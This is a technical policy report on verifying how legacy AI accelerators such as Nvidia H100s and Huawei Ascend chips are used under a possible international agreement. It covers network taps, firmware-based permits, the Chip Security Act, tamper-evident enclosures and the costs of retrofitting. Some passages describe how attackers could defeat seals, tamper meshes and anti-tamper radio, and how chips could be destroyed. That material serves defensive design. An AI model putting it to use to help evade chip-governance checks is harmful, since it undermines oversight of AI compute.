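The number of links is a drawback. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* counts 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per accelerator. Patel and colleagues count 14 per accelerator, perhaps because they leave out the network that connects one CloudMatrix to another. Each link has a transceiver at both ends and carries light in both directions, so covering all 3,456 links would take at least 6,912 splitters. The verifier could tap a random sample instead.

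The transceivers may also work poorly with splitters. They are linear pluggable optics, which save power by leaving out the chip that normally cleans up the signal, so each link probably has less light to spare. An engineer would have to test whether a link still worked after a splitter diverted part of the beam. The tap could hash the traffic without decoding it, but anyone checking the data behind a hash would need Huawei's specification for the UB protocol.

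A verifier who cared only about inference could leave the UB links alone and draw a boundary around the whole system. Zuo and colleagues measured 1,943 tokens a second per accelerator when generating text. If all 384 accelerators only generated text, they would produce about 746,000 tokens a second, or 187 megabytes a second at 250 bytes per token. A 10-gigabit network card could handle that easily.

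Two sets of network connections would cross the boundary, and the verifier would have to tap or disconnect both. Each server has a Huawei network card, called Qingtian, that connects it to the rest of the data centre. A separate network connects the accelerators to other CloudMatrix systems, and each of the 768 dies has its own interface to it.

Replacing the Qingtian cards with the verifier's own would be harder than replacing the network card in an H100 server, because Huawei's cloud software uses the Qingtian cards to assign accelerators to customers and configure the links between accelerators. A substitute card would have to do the same work. Even then, traffic on the UB and traffic between accelerators in different systems would not pass through it.

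None of this helps much with the 910B. Its usual server has eight accelerators that exchange data over electrical connections on the board, so a tap faces the same obstacles as in an H100 server.

### What Ascend firmware could support

The best public evidence on Ascend's security features comes from *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), a research prototype from Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich. The researchers tested their design on the 910A, an early Ascend model. The 910A's start-up resembles the H100's. Huawei burns a secret key into each chip's fuses during manufacture, and nobody can read the key out afterwards. When the chip starts, a control processor checks that Huawei has signed the firmware.

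The researchers used these features to build a confidential-computing mode that protects a customer's model and data from the owner of the server. They changed only firmware and other software, which shows that Huawei can add substantial new security functions to an Ascend chip after manufacture. The extra checks slowed inference by 0.91% for a very small language model and 0.028% for one with 8 billion parameters.

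One of the prototype's checks is close to what a pairing would need, because the chip won't run a model without valid approval from an outside party. Before the model runs, the customer uses a secret key shared with the chip to compute a short authentication code for the approved list of programs. The chip recomputes the code from the programs in its queue and aborts if the two codes differ. A module could take the customer's place and supply a permit instead of a code for a particular model. The control processor would be a natural place to run the pairing firmware, because it already intercepts every command from the host.

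Dhar and colleagues assume, however, that the accelerator is trustworthy and that only the rest of the server is hostile. Their design gives an American verifier no protection against Huawei, because Huawei's signature determines what the control processor will run. The protected mode is also optional for the customer, whereas a pairing has to bind an owner who would rather avoid it.

The prototype doesn't show what the 910B, 910C and 950PR can do. Before relying on a pairing, a verifier would need to know whether these chips kept the same start-up design, whether they block older firmware, and whether they can sign a report for someone other than Huawei. Similar questions apply to the management controllers, because Huawei's servers generally use the company's own design, iBMC. If Huawei makes the accelerator, host processor, management controller and network card, a verifier can't use one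 company's component to check another's.

### Signatures that one side distrusts

Signed firmware is of little use to a verifier if the prover can command the company that signed it. But if the verifier's government can command that company, the chips' owner has reason to refuse the update.

| Chips | Who signs the firmware | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend chips in China | Huawei | An American verifier, because China could order Huawei to sign firmware that makes false reports |
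| Nvidia chips in the United States | Nvidia | A Chinese verifier, because the US could order Nvidia to do the same |
| Nvidia chips in China | Nvidia | The Chinese owner, because the US could order Nvidia to disable the chips or collect data from them |

Google's TPUs are a more extreme case of the second row. Google designs the chips, runs most of them and controls their firmware, so the vendor and the prover are the same company.

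Distrust of a supplier extends to the chip's design as well as its firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Even with the specifications of both published, experts could not easily tell whether a weakness was deliberate. A reviewer of Nvidia's or Huawei's firmware would face the same difficulty with far more code to check.

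Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each build a security processor for the same device. Every message would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each government could then trust the device without trusting the other's processor. Countries outside both blocs could trust it too, if they did not expect the blocs to collude. Aarne and Petrie accept that the duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of a chip's price.

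An external retrofit could copy only part of this idea. A server could hold both an American module and a Chinese one, but nobody can add a second, independent security processor inside an H100 or a 910C. Using two modules would therefore protect against a compromised module but not a compromised chip.

They also suggest that each bloc build the protection for the other's chips, so that both have a motive to make it strong. They think this could work for a physical enclosure but not for the processor that issues permits, because a hidden flaw in the licensing mechanism might let one bloc restrict the other's chips. This is the main danger in a pairing for a state that already depends on foreign accelerators.

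### China's questions about the H20

Chinese officials raised this danger publicly in 2025. In mid-July, Nvidia said it would resume selling the H20, a slower relative of the H100 that it had designed for China to comply with US export controls. Two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and asked it to explain alleged security risks from backdoors in the chip and to submit supporting documents.

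The regulator's statement gave two reasons for concern. American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and American AI experts had reportedly said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The regulator opened a formal inquiry on these grounds, without publishing evidence of an actual backdoor.

Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in switch would give hackers and hostile states a single point to attack. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning. It was a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages, and it turned out to have security flaws. He also rejected the comparison between such a switch and the features that find or erase a lost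 phone, because the phone's owner controls those features and can decline them.

Reber's objection is strongest against a hidden or compulsory control that the owner cannot refuse. It is weaker against a published update that the owner installs under a treaty its government has agreed to. But once the update was installed, expiring permits would bind the owner. Nvidia could reasonably call that a kill switch, and an attacker who stole the module's key could exploit the single point of failure that Reber described.

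The denial did not restore Nvidia's position in China. MEXC News reports that Beijing blocked or discouraged purchases of Nvidia products over security worries. Concern about backdoors was probably only part of the reason, since the restrictions also brought customers to Huawei. If so, further assurances from Nvidia would not be enough to change Beijing's policy.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the American proposal behind the dispute, is close to becoming law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips, and members of both parties sponsored a version in the House.

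Congress has since softened the bill, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, that version did not force companies to fit tracking technology or a remote shutdown function, and it accepted some existing security practices as sufficient. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes a clause that bars the required mechanisms from affecting how the chips function. A pairing that slowed an H100 without a permit would conflict with such a clause.

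In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defence act. The Trump administration had not endorsed the bill at that point. In early December, the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to keep it in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the defence act, as they have every year for half a century. Eastland writes that the bill directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring" on advanced chips sent abroad. A company might therefore be able to comply by keeping good records instead of installing new firmware.

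The bill would do little about chips already in use. An August text from the House Rules Committee (2025) requires the mechanism before a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The rule would cover a chip in a Malaysian data centre if its owner sold it to another Malaysian company, but not if it stayed where it was. It would cover a chip in Texas only if someone sent it abroad.

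According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the bill would also let the Commerce Department verify the location and ownership of exported chips and keep a record of their users. Such a record would only help an inspector find chips, and it would not include Huawei's.

The bill has already shown how quickly a vendor can respond to pressure. Nvidia belongs to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Yet it announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds while senators were deciding whether to make tracking compulsory, on the Monday before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared at a Senate hearing. China could presumably get Huawei to act at least as quickly, since its 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

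### Smuggled and unsupported chips

Some owners of Nvidia chips have no relationship with the company. A shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Some shipments contain a handful of chips, while others contain 10,000 and go straight into a data centre. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks that have each made deals worth more than $100 million.

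A smuggled H100 checks firmware in the same way as any other H100, so it would accept a signed pairing update. The obstacle is getting the owner to install one, because the update would restrict the owner's hardware and enrolling the chip could expose the supplier. Enrolment would identify the chip to Nvidia, which could look up the original buyer, and American investigators could then trace the route the chip had taken.

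The parties could agree to an amnesty in which China declares smuggled chips and the United States promises not to punish anyone over them. US export rules forbid companies to service goods that they know someone exported illegally, so the US government would also have to authorise Nvidia to supply the firmware. China might still prefer to keep quiet about the chips, since they would be a large reserve if it expected the agreement to fail. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled total is 660,000 H100-equivalents.

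Even chips that were never smuggled can lose their vendor's support. A vendor may stop writing firmware for an old generation or go out of business, and a legal buyer may resell chips to someone the vendor doesn't know. If the holder of a signing key loses or destroys it, the chips that depend on it can never accept a pairing. An agreement would have to require the owners of such chips to retire them or submit them to another form of checking.

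### Whether an agreement would change the vendors' incentives

The evidence so far comes from a period without an agreement, and an agreement could change both Nvidia's and China's positions. Nvidia was resisting a law that would impose costs on its products and alarm its foreign customers without benefiting the company. China was reacting to a control that only Washington would hold.

Nvidia would have a commercial reason to cooperate. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could check how buyers used exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to entire countries, and American companies could earn more. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, and according to Eastland it has stopped selling the H200 there. Nvidia would find it easier to accept a pairing that reopened the market than one that only added risk.

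The two governments could also order their vendors to cooperate, just as states that join arms control treaties require their own industries to comply. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a severe enough threat can make rivals cooperate quickly. Technical preparation might then be the main constraint. Neither vendor would probably be starting from nothing, given *Ascend-CC* and the H100's existing features.

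The opposing argument is that China needs Nvidia less than it used to. In 2024 Nvidia sold about a million H20s, but Huawei now supplies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and DeepSeek has optimised its V4 model for Ascend chips. As its Nvidia chips age, China gains less from an arrangement that keeps them running and can more easily refuse firmware from an American company. Huawei cannot make enough accelerators to meet demand, so Chinese officials would be reluctant to accept a mechanism that might shut some of them down because of a fault or a dispute.

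Government orders would also not make the firmware more credible, because the more easily a state can secure its vendor's consent, the less the other state can rely on the result. If Washington can compel Nvidia to write a pairing, it can also compel Nvidia to write an exception, and the same is true of Beijing and Huawei.

An agreement would therefore be more likely to get the firmware made than to get both sides to trust it. Nvidia and Huawei would probably sign pairing updates if both governments wanted them, at least for the models they still support. The updates could help if the two sides mainly fear error or disobedience by companies, because a company cannot forge its vendor's signature. They would protect much less against a government that had decided to cheat.

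Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with an interim standard based on existing technology and later replace it with a design that both sides have examined or built together. Firmware for the H100 and the 910C could serve in the interim, but its value would depend on evidence from equipment that neither vendor controls, such as splitters on the CloudMatrix's fibres or a current probe on an H100's power supply.

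## Rebuilding boards and sealing servers

A power probe, network card or pairing module is of little use if the owner can open the server and rewire the parts around it. Engineers could either build new boards that route an accelerator's power and data through the verifier's circuits, or put the existing boards in a case that nobody can open unnoticed. New boards would give a verifier more control, but they need Nvidia's cooperation and put expensive chips at risk. Sealed cases are the more realistic retrofit, and their main difficulties are heat and repairs.

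### What would change at each level

Engineers could alter an H100 system at any of four levels.

| Level | Who controls the design | What engineers would have to requalify | What happens to the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module under one accelerator | Nvidia | Power circuits, NVLink and PCIe signals, contact with the heat sink | A technician has to desolder it |
| Eight-chip baseboard | Nvidia | NVLink signals between accelerators and switches, power for eight modules | It moves with its module, which unplugs |
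| Server | Nvidia for the DGX, otherwise companies such as Dell and Supermicro | Airflow, and PCIe signals if cards or cables change | It stays in place |
| Rack | The rack's maker and the data centre operator | Cooling, power feeds, access for repairs | It stays in place |

The module offers the most control because all of an H100's power, PCIe and NVLink connections run through it. A new module could hold a guarantee processor that reads everything the chip exchanges with other devices and cuts the chip's power if it lacks permission. A verifier's network card, by comparison, handles at most about 10% of that traffic.

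Signal quality is the main obstacle. One pair of NVLink tracks carries about 100 gigabits a second, and each extra connector, chip or centimetre of track weakens the signal. Supplying power is nearly as difficult, since the module has to deliver several hundred amps to the processor at around one volt and respond to sudden jumps in demand. Nvidia does not publish the module's circuit layout or the full NVLink specification, so an outside company would have to reconstruct both. AMD's accelerators are easier in this respect because they use OAM, an open standard for the size and connector of such modules.

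A new baseboard could tap the NVLink tracks between the accelerators and the switch chips. The baseboard is also a natural security boundary. Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode already places all eight accelerators and the four switches inside a single confidential virtual machine, whose contents the server's owner cannot read. But only Nvidia makes the switches, and it solders them to the baseboard. Replacing the baseboards for a million accelerators in 125,000 servers would require 500,000 switches, either new or salvaged from the old boards.

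Changes to the server or the rack avoid these problems because the accelerators and their fast links stay as they are. A technician might replace the lid, add sensors and close unused openings. The server maker would still have to confirm that the machine stays cool enough.

At every level, the manufacturer could refuse to honour its warranty on altered hardware. Somebody else would then have to pay for accelerators that failed after the retrofit. These would include many that would have failed anyway, because it is hard to prove which failures the retrofit caused.

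### Moving an accelerator to a new module

A technician can unplug a module with ordinary tools, but removing the accelerator package from its module is much harder because thousands of tiny solder balls connect the two. The technician has to heat the package until the solder melts, lift it off, clean it, attach new balls and solder it to the new board. The package holds the processor and its memory stacks on a shared layer of silicon. The package's materials expand at different rates, so each round of heating can warp it or cause a cracked joint, which only an X-ray would reveal.

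Processors could be moved from accelerators already in use to redesigned modules. Workshops in China already transfer the processors of Nvidia's gaming cards to new boards with more memory, but those processors have simpler packages and a failed transfer costs far less. If 2% of H100 transfers failed, at a price of $30,000 per chip, the expected loss would be $600 per transfer, excluding the new module and labour. Redesigned modules therefore make more sense for accelerators that Nvidia has not yet assembled.

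### Seals and cameras

The simplest enclosure is the server's existing case with seals across its openings. A good seal has a random pattern that nobody can copy. An inspector photographs the pattern at installation and checks the seal against the photograph on the next visit. Petrie and Aarne think the seals and round-the-clock cameras used in nuclear monitoring would be fairly simple to adapt, especially since most data centres already have cameras.

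Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but an owner who wants to do a large training run has to defeat the seals on hundreds of servers without a mistake. Three hundred random inspections would probably expose an owner who had opened 1% of the servers. If inspectors recognised only half of the broken seals, they would need about 600 inspections for the same confidence.

Extra layers help with detection only if the inspector can see them. Entrust's *Physical Security*, a manual for a small cryptographic device, describes an epoxy coating that would show signs of an attack but sits inside a sealed case. An inspector can't check the epoxy without breaking the seal, so the coating slows an attacker down but provides no evidence.

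The owner of the building could replay old camera footage, so each government would need a feed that it could authenticate, from cameras that both had examined. Even then, seals and cameras only show whether someone opened the server. To learn what the accelerators were computing, the verifier still needs a sensor, tap or module inside it.

### Meshes and physically unclonable functions

An enclosure can also monitor itself for tampering. One method is to cover the inside of the case with a fine conductive track that winds back and forth. A circuit continuously measures the track's resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill or probe breaks or disturbs the track. The circuit needs a battery because an attacker could otherwise disconnect the power before opening the case.

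A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns small manufacturing differences into a secret key and needs no battery. The enclosure could measure the electrical properties of its own mesh each time it starts and derive the key from them. If someone drills through the wall, the measurements change, so the module inside can't recreate its key or sign reports.

According to Petrie and Aarne, generating the key may take seconds, while active sensing responds within milliseconds, so a fast attack could succeed before the enclosure detected it. The key also passes through wires and registers whenever the module uses it, and an attacker might read it there with a probe or a laser. A designer could route those wires so that nobody could reach them without first destroying the PUF.

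One option is to use the module's key to lock the accelerator by encrypting firmware that the chip needs to run. But an attacker who obtained the unencrypted firmware once could unlock every chip, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. On an H100, the lock would fail even without a leak, because owners already have ordinary firmware that the chip accepts. For chips already in use, a physical unclonable function (PUF) can therefore protect the module's key but can't stop the chip from working without the module.

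### Radio fingerprints

A mesh has to cover every surface, which is awkward in a server full of fans, vents and cables. *Anti-tamper radio* avoids this by filling the case with radio waves. *Anti Tamper Radio System Level Tamper Detection for Computing Systems* (2021) describes a design in which a transmitter inside the enclosure sends a signal and a receiver records how the walls and components alter it. This recording serves as a reference fingerprint of the interior, and the system raises an alarm if a later measurement differs too much from it.

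Ruhr University Bochum's *when the hardware traps criminals* reports that PHYSEC, a German IT company, already uses the method commercially. But changes in temperature and humidity also alter the fingerprint, and an accelerator's temperature changes whenever its workload does. A strict threshold would produce false alarms, while a loose one might miss a thin probe. The detection tests that Petrie and Aarne found had used only metal probes.

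*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) raises two further objections. The original design relied on attackers being unable to predict how their tampering would change the signal, but a determined attacker might build a replica of the enclosure and practise on it. A government that owns thousands of identical servers could plausibly do this. The radio waves also have to reach every part of the case, which is harder when an engineer adds the radio to an existing computer. The 2025 design adds a panel whose reflections can be changed electronically, so the radio environment is no longer fixed.

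### Disabling a chip after tampering

To restrain a government that openly abandons the agreement, the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator before anyone could remove it. If the only aim is to protect secrets, the enclosure can erase its keys and data instead. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each unit also send a frequent signal that it is intact, so that a missing signal prompts an investigation.

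Three ways to disable the chip have been proposed. Capacitors could store charge during normal operation and release it into critical circuits. This is the best candidate for a retrofit because it needs only simple additional parts and no change to the accelerator itself. Designers could also scatter antifuses, which are tiny connections that a high voltage makes permanent, throughout the chip so that triggering them makes it useless, but they would have to add them to the design before manufacture. A more experimental method would use a reactive material called nanothermite to burn the chip's surface.

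The destructive part can be cheap. In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at a security conference in Las Vegas, Mehmet reported destroying an older Nvidia accelerator, the P100, with a commercial detonator that costs about $9. Any real use would require explosives permits and certified containment.

False alarms would cost much more than the parts. If 1% of a million single-chip enclosures destroyed their $30,000 accelerators by mistake each year, the owners' annual loss would be $300 million. Adding sensors for light, radiation, voltage and temperature would make an attack harder but also create more ways to trigger a false alarm. A rival state might learn to trigger the destruction deliberately. China objected to a suspected remote switch in the H20, so it would be unlikely to welcome a foreign module that could physically destroy its chips.

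### Heat

Commercial secure enclosures mostly protect small cryptographic processors that produce little heat. An H100 produces up to 700 watts of heat and a B200 up to 1,200. An enclosure for either chip has to let this heat out without leaving a gap for an attacker's tools.

If the protective layer lies between the chip and its heat sink, all the heat has to cross it. The temperature difference across the layer is

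ΔT = P × t / (k × A)

where P is the power, t the layer's thickness, k its thermal conductivity and A its area. The H100's processor has an area of about 8 square centimetres. Polyimide, the plastic in most flexible circuits, has a conductivity of about 0.2 watts per metre per degree. If all 700 watts crossed a polyimide mesh a tenth of a millimetre thick, the difference would be about 430°C, which would destroy the chip. A material that conducted 25 times as well would reduce it to about 17°C. This might be tolerable, but the chip would have less room to run at full speed on a hot day.

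A case around the whole server avoids that layer but has to let cooling air through. An eight-chip H100 server uses about 10 kilowatts. If the air warms by 15°C inside the server, the fans have to move about 0.55 cubic metres a second. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam with no straight path to the inside, and using radio to detect changes in the foam's shape. The foam would resist the airflow, so the server might need stronger fans or a lower power limit.

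Liquid cooling is easier to seal because the pipes are narrow. They could pass through the wall behind a similar barrier. Alternatively, the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no coolant would cross the boundary. Either design would suit Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which already use liquid cooling, better than the air-cooled servers that hold most H100s.

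### Repairs and the size of the sealed unit

Accelerators break, and technicians have to reach them. The table assumes, for illustration, that 5% of accelerators need a physical repair each year.

| Sealed unit | Accelerators inside | Units for a million accelerators | Chance of at least one repair in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 1 | 1,000,000 | 5% |
| One server | 8 | 125,000 | 34% |
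| Rack of four servers | 32 | 31,250 | 81% |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | about 13,900 | 98% |

The fleet has about 50,000 failures a year whatever the size of the sealed unit, but a larger unit lets a technician reach more working accelerators during each repair. An owner who used repairs as cover for tampering could reach only the failed chip in a single-chip enclosure, but could also reach 71 others in an NVL72.

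A larger unit also gives an attacker more accelerators per successful break-in and has more surface where a flaw could go unnoticed. But engineers can design it sooner, because it doesn't have to fit tightly around a particular chip and can follow a standard tray or rack size. Single-chip protection would be most secure if the guarantee logic were part of the chip, because an attacker would then need equipment such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale. Legacy chips don't have this logic, so a retrofit gains less from a tight enclosure.

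Owners could open sealed servers less often by including spare accelerators and leaving failed ones in place. At a 5% annual failure rate, keeping full capacity for two years would take about 10% more accelerators, at a cost of about $3,000 for each one in use. In an NVL72, the accelerators all connect through central switches, so the rest can work around a failure. Petrie and Aarne note that working around failures is harder in Google's TPU systems, where data passes from chip to chip across a grid.

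A cheaper arrangement would leave the parts that fail most often, such as fans and power supplies, outside the sealed area. Technicians could swap a whole sealed server for a spare, and both parties could watch the repair in a separate room. For most H100s, sealing the whole server is probably the best compromise, because each opening exposes only eight accelerators and the case already exists.

### Securing the building instead

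The data centre itself could also serve as the enclosure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of fences, cameras and entrances as highly feasible within two years. Such monitoring can reveal when chips are removed or new equipment arrives, but a technician already inside could still move a cable.

Plans for secure AI facilities combine several of these levels. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, radio shielding, and shielded enclosures around the racks that process protected models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites with one-way data links and says they can be built now with proven technology. It acknowledges that restricted access, limited connectivity, and fixed software make such sites unsuitable for general use.

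Both plans protect a model from thieves and assume that the facility's operator wants the protection to work. Under an agreement between rivals, the operator may be the attacker, and it has physical access to the whole facility. The forum post *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs* explains that if the defender guards the accelerators in something like a military base, the enclosures only have to slow an intruder down, and technicians can open them for maintenance. A verifier has this advantage only if the prover lets it station its own staff or equipment at the site.

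### Products and prototypes

A few companies sell or are developing suitable enclosures. TamperSec, a start-up recruiting in London and San Francisco, develops enclosures that should stop attackers from altering AI chips, stealing models or disabling governance mechanisms. It advertised for an engineer to design sensor layers, conductive traces and shielding and test them under heat and electromagnetic interference, and for someone to find early customers and arrange pilot projects. These roles suggest the product was still some way from mass installation.

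*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecaster's blog post from early 2026, lists TamperSec's enclosure as a retrofit for existing high-performance servers. It also mentions Earendil, a start-up working on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. The forecaster found little public information about either product's security.

More mature products exist, but they are complete devices. *Private Machines*, a listing in the software company HashiCorp's partner directory, describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server certified at level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the highest level of an American standard for cryptographic hardware. An owner would have to buy the server and could not fit its protection around an H100.

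When Petrie and Aarne surveyed the market in April 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold the only four devices certified at that level. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures. For a large fleet, the cost of each additional break-in matters most, but they found it hard to estimate.

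### The research still to do

Petrie and Aarne set out a roadmap of four projects through which an outside team could develop a flexHEG system without a chipmaker's help, at a cost of $10 million to $100 million.

| Project | Estimated effort |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 2–4 person-years to study existing network cards, 10–40 to design a new processor |
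| Records of declared work and checks on them | About 20 person-years, plus 4 for translation software |
| Automatic checks against agreed rules | 4 person-years for basic rules, at least 10 more for complex ones |

The total ranges from 42 person-years, with basic rules only, to at least 92. If a person-year costs $300,000, that is about $13 million to $28 million. The rest of the larger budget would have to cover test chips, equipment and attempts by outside specialists to break the system.

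The enclosure is the smallest project and the most useful for legacy chips. Petrie and Aarne want results within one to three years, so they would start with existing seals, locks and cameras. The team would study how often accelerators need maintenance, then test its designs under realistic conditions. It would write rules for repairs so that an owner could not pass off tampering as maintenance. The estimate covers only tamper evidence. An enclosure that could resist a government's open attack might need a separate project, perhaps with access to classified research.

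Petrie and Aarne expect deployment within two to four years if the components fit existing hardware easily. Otherwise, owners would have to wait for chipmakers to build the functions in. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Meeting that deadline now looks very unlikely. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, flexHEG projects received about $4 million and demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, but none was active by early 2026.

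### The cost of retrofitting a million chips

A million accelerators at $30,000 each cost $30 billion. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would bear cost increases of 1%, 5% or 20%, depending on conditions, which would allow budgets of $300, $1,500 or $6,000 per chip.

The price still seems reasonable if it includes the rest of the server. Bomfather, a GPU security company promoting a cheaper alternative, says that a server with eight H200s costs at least $250,000, or about $31,000 per accelerator. One with eight B200s costs at least $375,000, or about $47,000 per accelerator. For a B200, the three budgets would be about $470, $2,340 and $9,400. A used H100 is probably worth less than $30,000, so the same percentages would give smaller budgets for the chips that most need a retrofit.

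Labour is a modest part of the cost. If two technicians spend four hours on each server at $100 an hour each, including overheads, labour costs $800 per server, or $100 per chip. At that rate, the million chips would take a million working hours, about a year's work for 550 people. Applying seals alone might take one technician an hour, or roughly $12 per chip, while moving eight modules to a new baseboard and testing them could take two people a full day, or roughly $200 per chip.

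Taking a chip offline for a day costs the owner what it would have earned, which is $60 at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour. The table shows what remains for equipment after $100 of labour and $60 of lost rent.

| Share of chip price | Budget per chip | Budget for a million chips | Left for equipment, per eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $300 | $0.3 billion | $1,120 |
| 5% | $1,500 | $1.5 billion | $10,720 |
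| 20% | $6,000 | $6 billion | $46,720 |

The smallest budget could pay for seals and perhaps a simple sensor. About $10,000 per server might cover a custom case with active sensing and a verifier's network card. A new baseboard would probably need the largest budget, since it requires four switch chips and the verifier's own circuits.

A busy inference provider could lose much more than the rent. Cankaya estimates that a 256-chip pod earns about $100,000 a day, which is about $390 per chip. At that rate, one day's lost revenue would exceed the whole 1% budget. Owners could avoid most of this loss by fitting the equipment during planned maintenance or before a server enters service.

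Sealing also creates a recurring cost if a broken server has to wait for an inspector. The annual cost per chip is approximately

f × n × R

where f is the share of chips that fail each year, n the number of chips in each sealed unit and R the value of one chip-day. If every failure stops the whole unit for one extra day, a 5% failure rate and a $60 chip-day give $24 a year for an eight-chip server and $216 for an NVL72. Over four years, the delays would cost about $100 per chip in the server and $860 in the rack. The operator could reduce the second figure by keeping the rack running and saving up several repairs for one visit.

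Research adds little to the cost per chip by comparison. Even the full $100 million roadmap would cost $100 per chip if owners retrofitted one million chips, and $10 if they retrofitted ten million.

### Replacing old chips or waiting them out

An agreement could require owners to replace legacy chips instead of retrofitting them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Their 4 million figure comes from an estimate of all the data centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023, only about half a million of which were H100s.

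The fleet has since grown far beyond that. At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, replacing the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 would cost $600 billion, and replacing the roughly 32 million sold by mid-2026 would cost $960 billion. Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Nvidia rates a B200 at about 2.3 times the H100's 8-bit speed, so using B200s at Bomfather's server price would lower the mid-2026 total to about $650 billion.

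These figures overstate the economic loss, because owners replace old accelerators anyway. If a chip has one year of useful life left out of five, retiring it early wastes perhaps a fifth of its price. But replacement would still have to wait for new designs, since today's chips also lack built-in support for a verification module. Even then, producing the replacements would take time. If the fleet grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, factories added about 20 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, replacing the entire mid-2026 fleet of 32 million would take the whole industry about 19 months.

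The cheapest option is to build verification into new chips and wait for the old ones to become uncompetitive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. That includes 1 to 4 years for chipmakers to change all the leading designs, and 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new generation's launch for older accelerators to stop being useful for frontier development. If chipmakers began at the end of 2026, the wait would end between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

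The more recent growth figures shorten this estimate only slightly. Petrie and Aarne used Epoch AI data showing that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubled every 10 months. At the newer rate of 2.6-fold growth a year, it doubles every 8.7 months. If displacement sped up in proportion, it would take 2.4 to 3.4 years, for a total of 3.4 to 7.4 years.

The rollout of Nvidia's Blackwell chips suggests a slower pace. Nvidia began shipping them in volume around the start of 2025, and by mid-2026 they made up half of the world's AI computing power. With total computing power growing 2.6-fold a year, their share would have reached about 76% if every accelerator sold in those 18 months had been a Blackwell. Other vendors' chips and older Nvidia designs made up the difference. A generation of verifiable chips would face the same delay unless all the main vendors switched together.

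*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives longer timelines for the most secure designs, with 3 to 7 years to develop fully tamper-proof hardware and another 3 to 5 to replace the chips in major data centres. Retrofitted tamper-evident hardware could be in wide use after 3 to 8 years. At the slow end of that range, a retrofit would save little time over waiting for new chips. The author calls these dates feasible rather than likely, and is quite unsure about the development times.

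Waiting also lets the legacy fleet grow before it becomes less important. If growth continued at 2.6-fold a year, a one-year redesign would leave about 83 million H100-equivalents without built-in verification. One per cent of them would equal about 400 times the number of accelerators DeepSeek used to train V3. These chips would keep working after newer ones had overtaken them. Baker and colleagues point out that developers need less computing power over time to reach a given capability, so chips too old for the frontier could still train a model that an agreement forbids.

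## Verifying old chips without a module on each one

Accelerators without a module still have serial numbers, sales records and physical locations, and people still have to install and run them. A verifier can use this information to count the chips and control where they go, and it can question the people involved. It can also repeat some of the work that the chips' owner declares. Many of these methods have precedents in arms control, and some could start almost immediately. They are much better at establishing where known chips are than what those chips compute.

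### A census and a registry

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the flexHEG study, proposes a plan for chips that lack verification hardware. The plan starts with a census based on chipmakers' sales records and any existing government registries. A registry then lists each chip with its owner and, ideally, its location.

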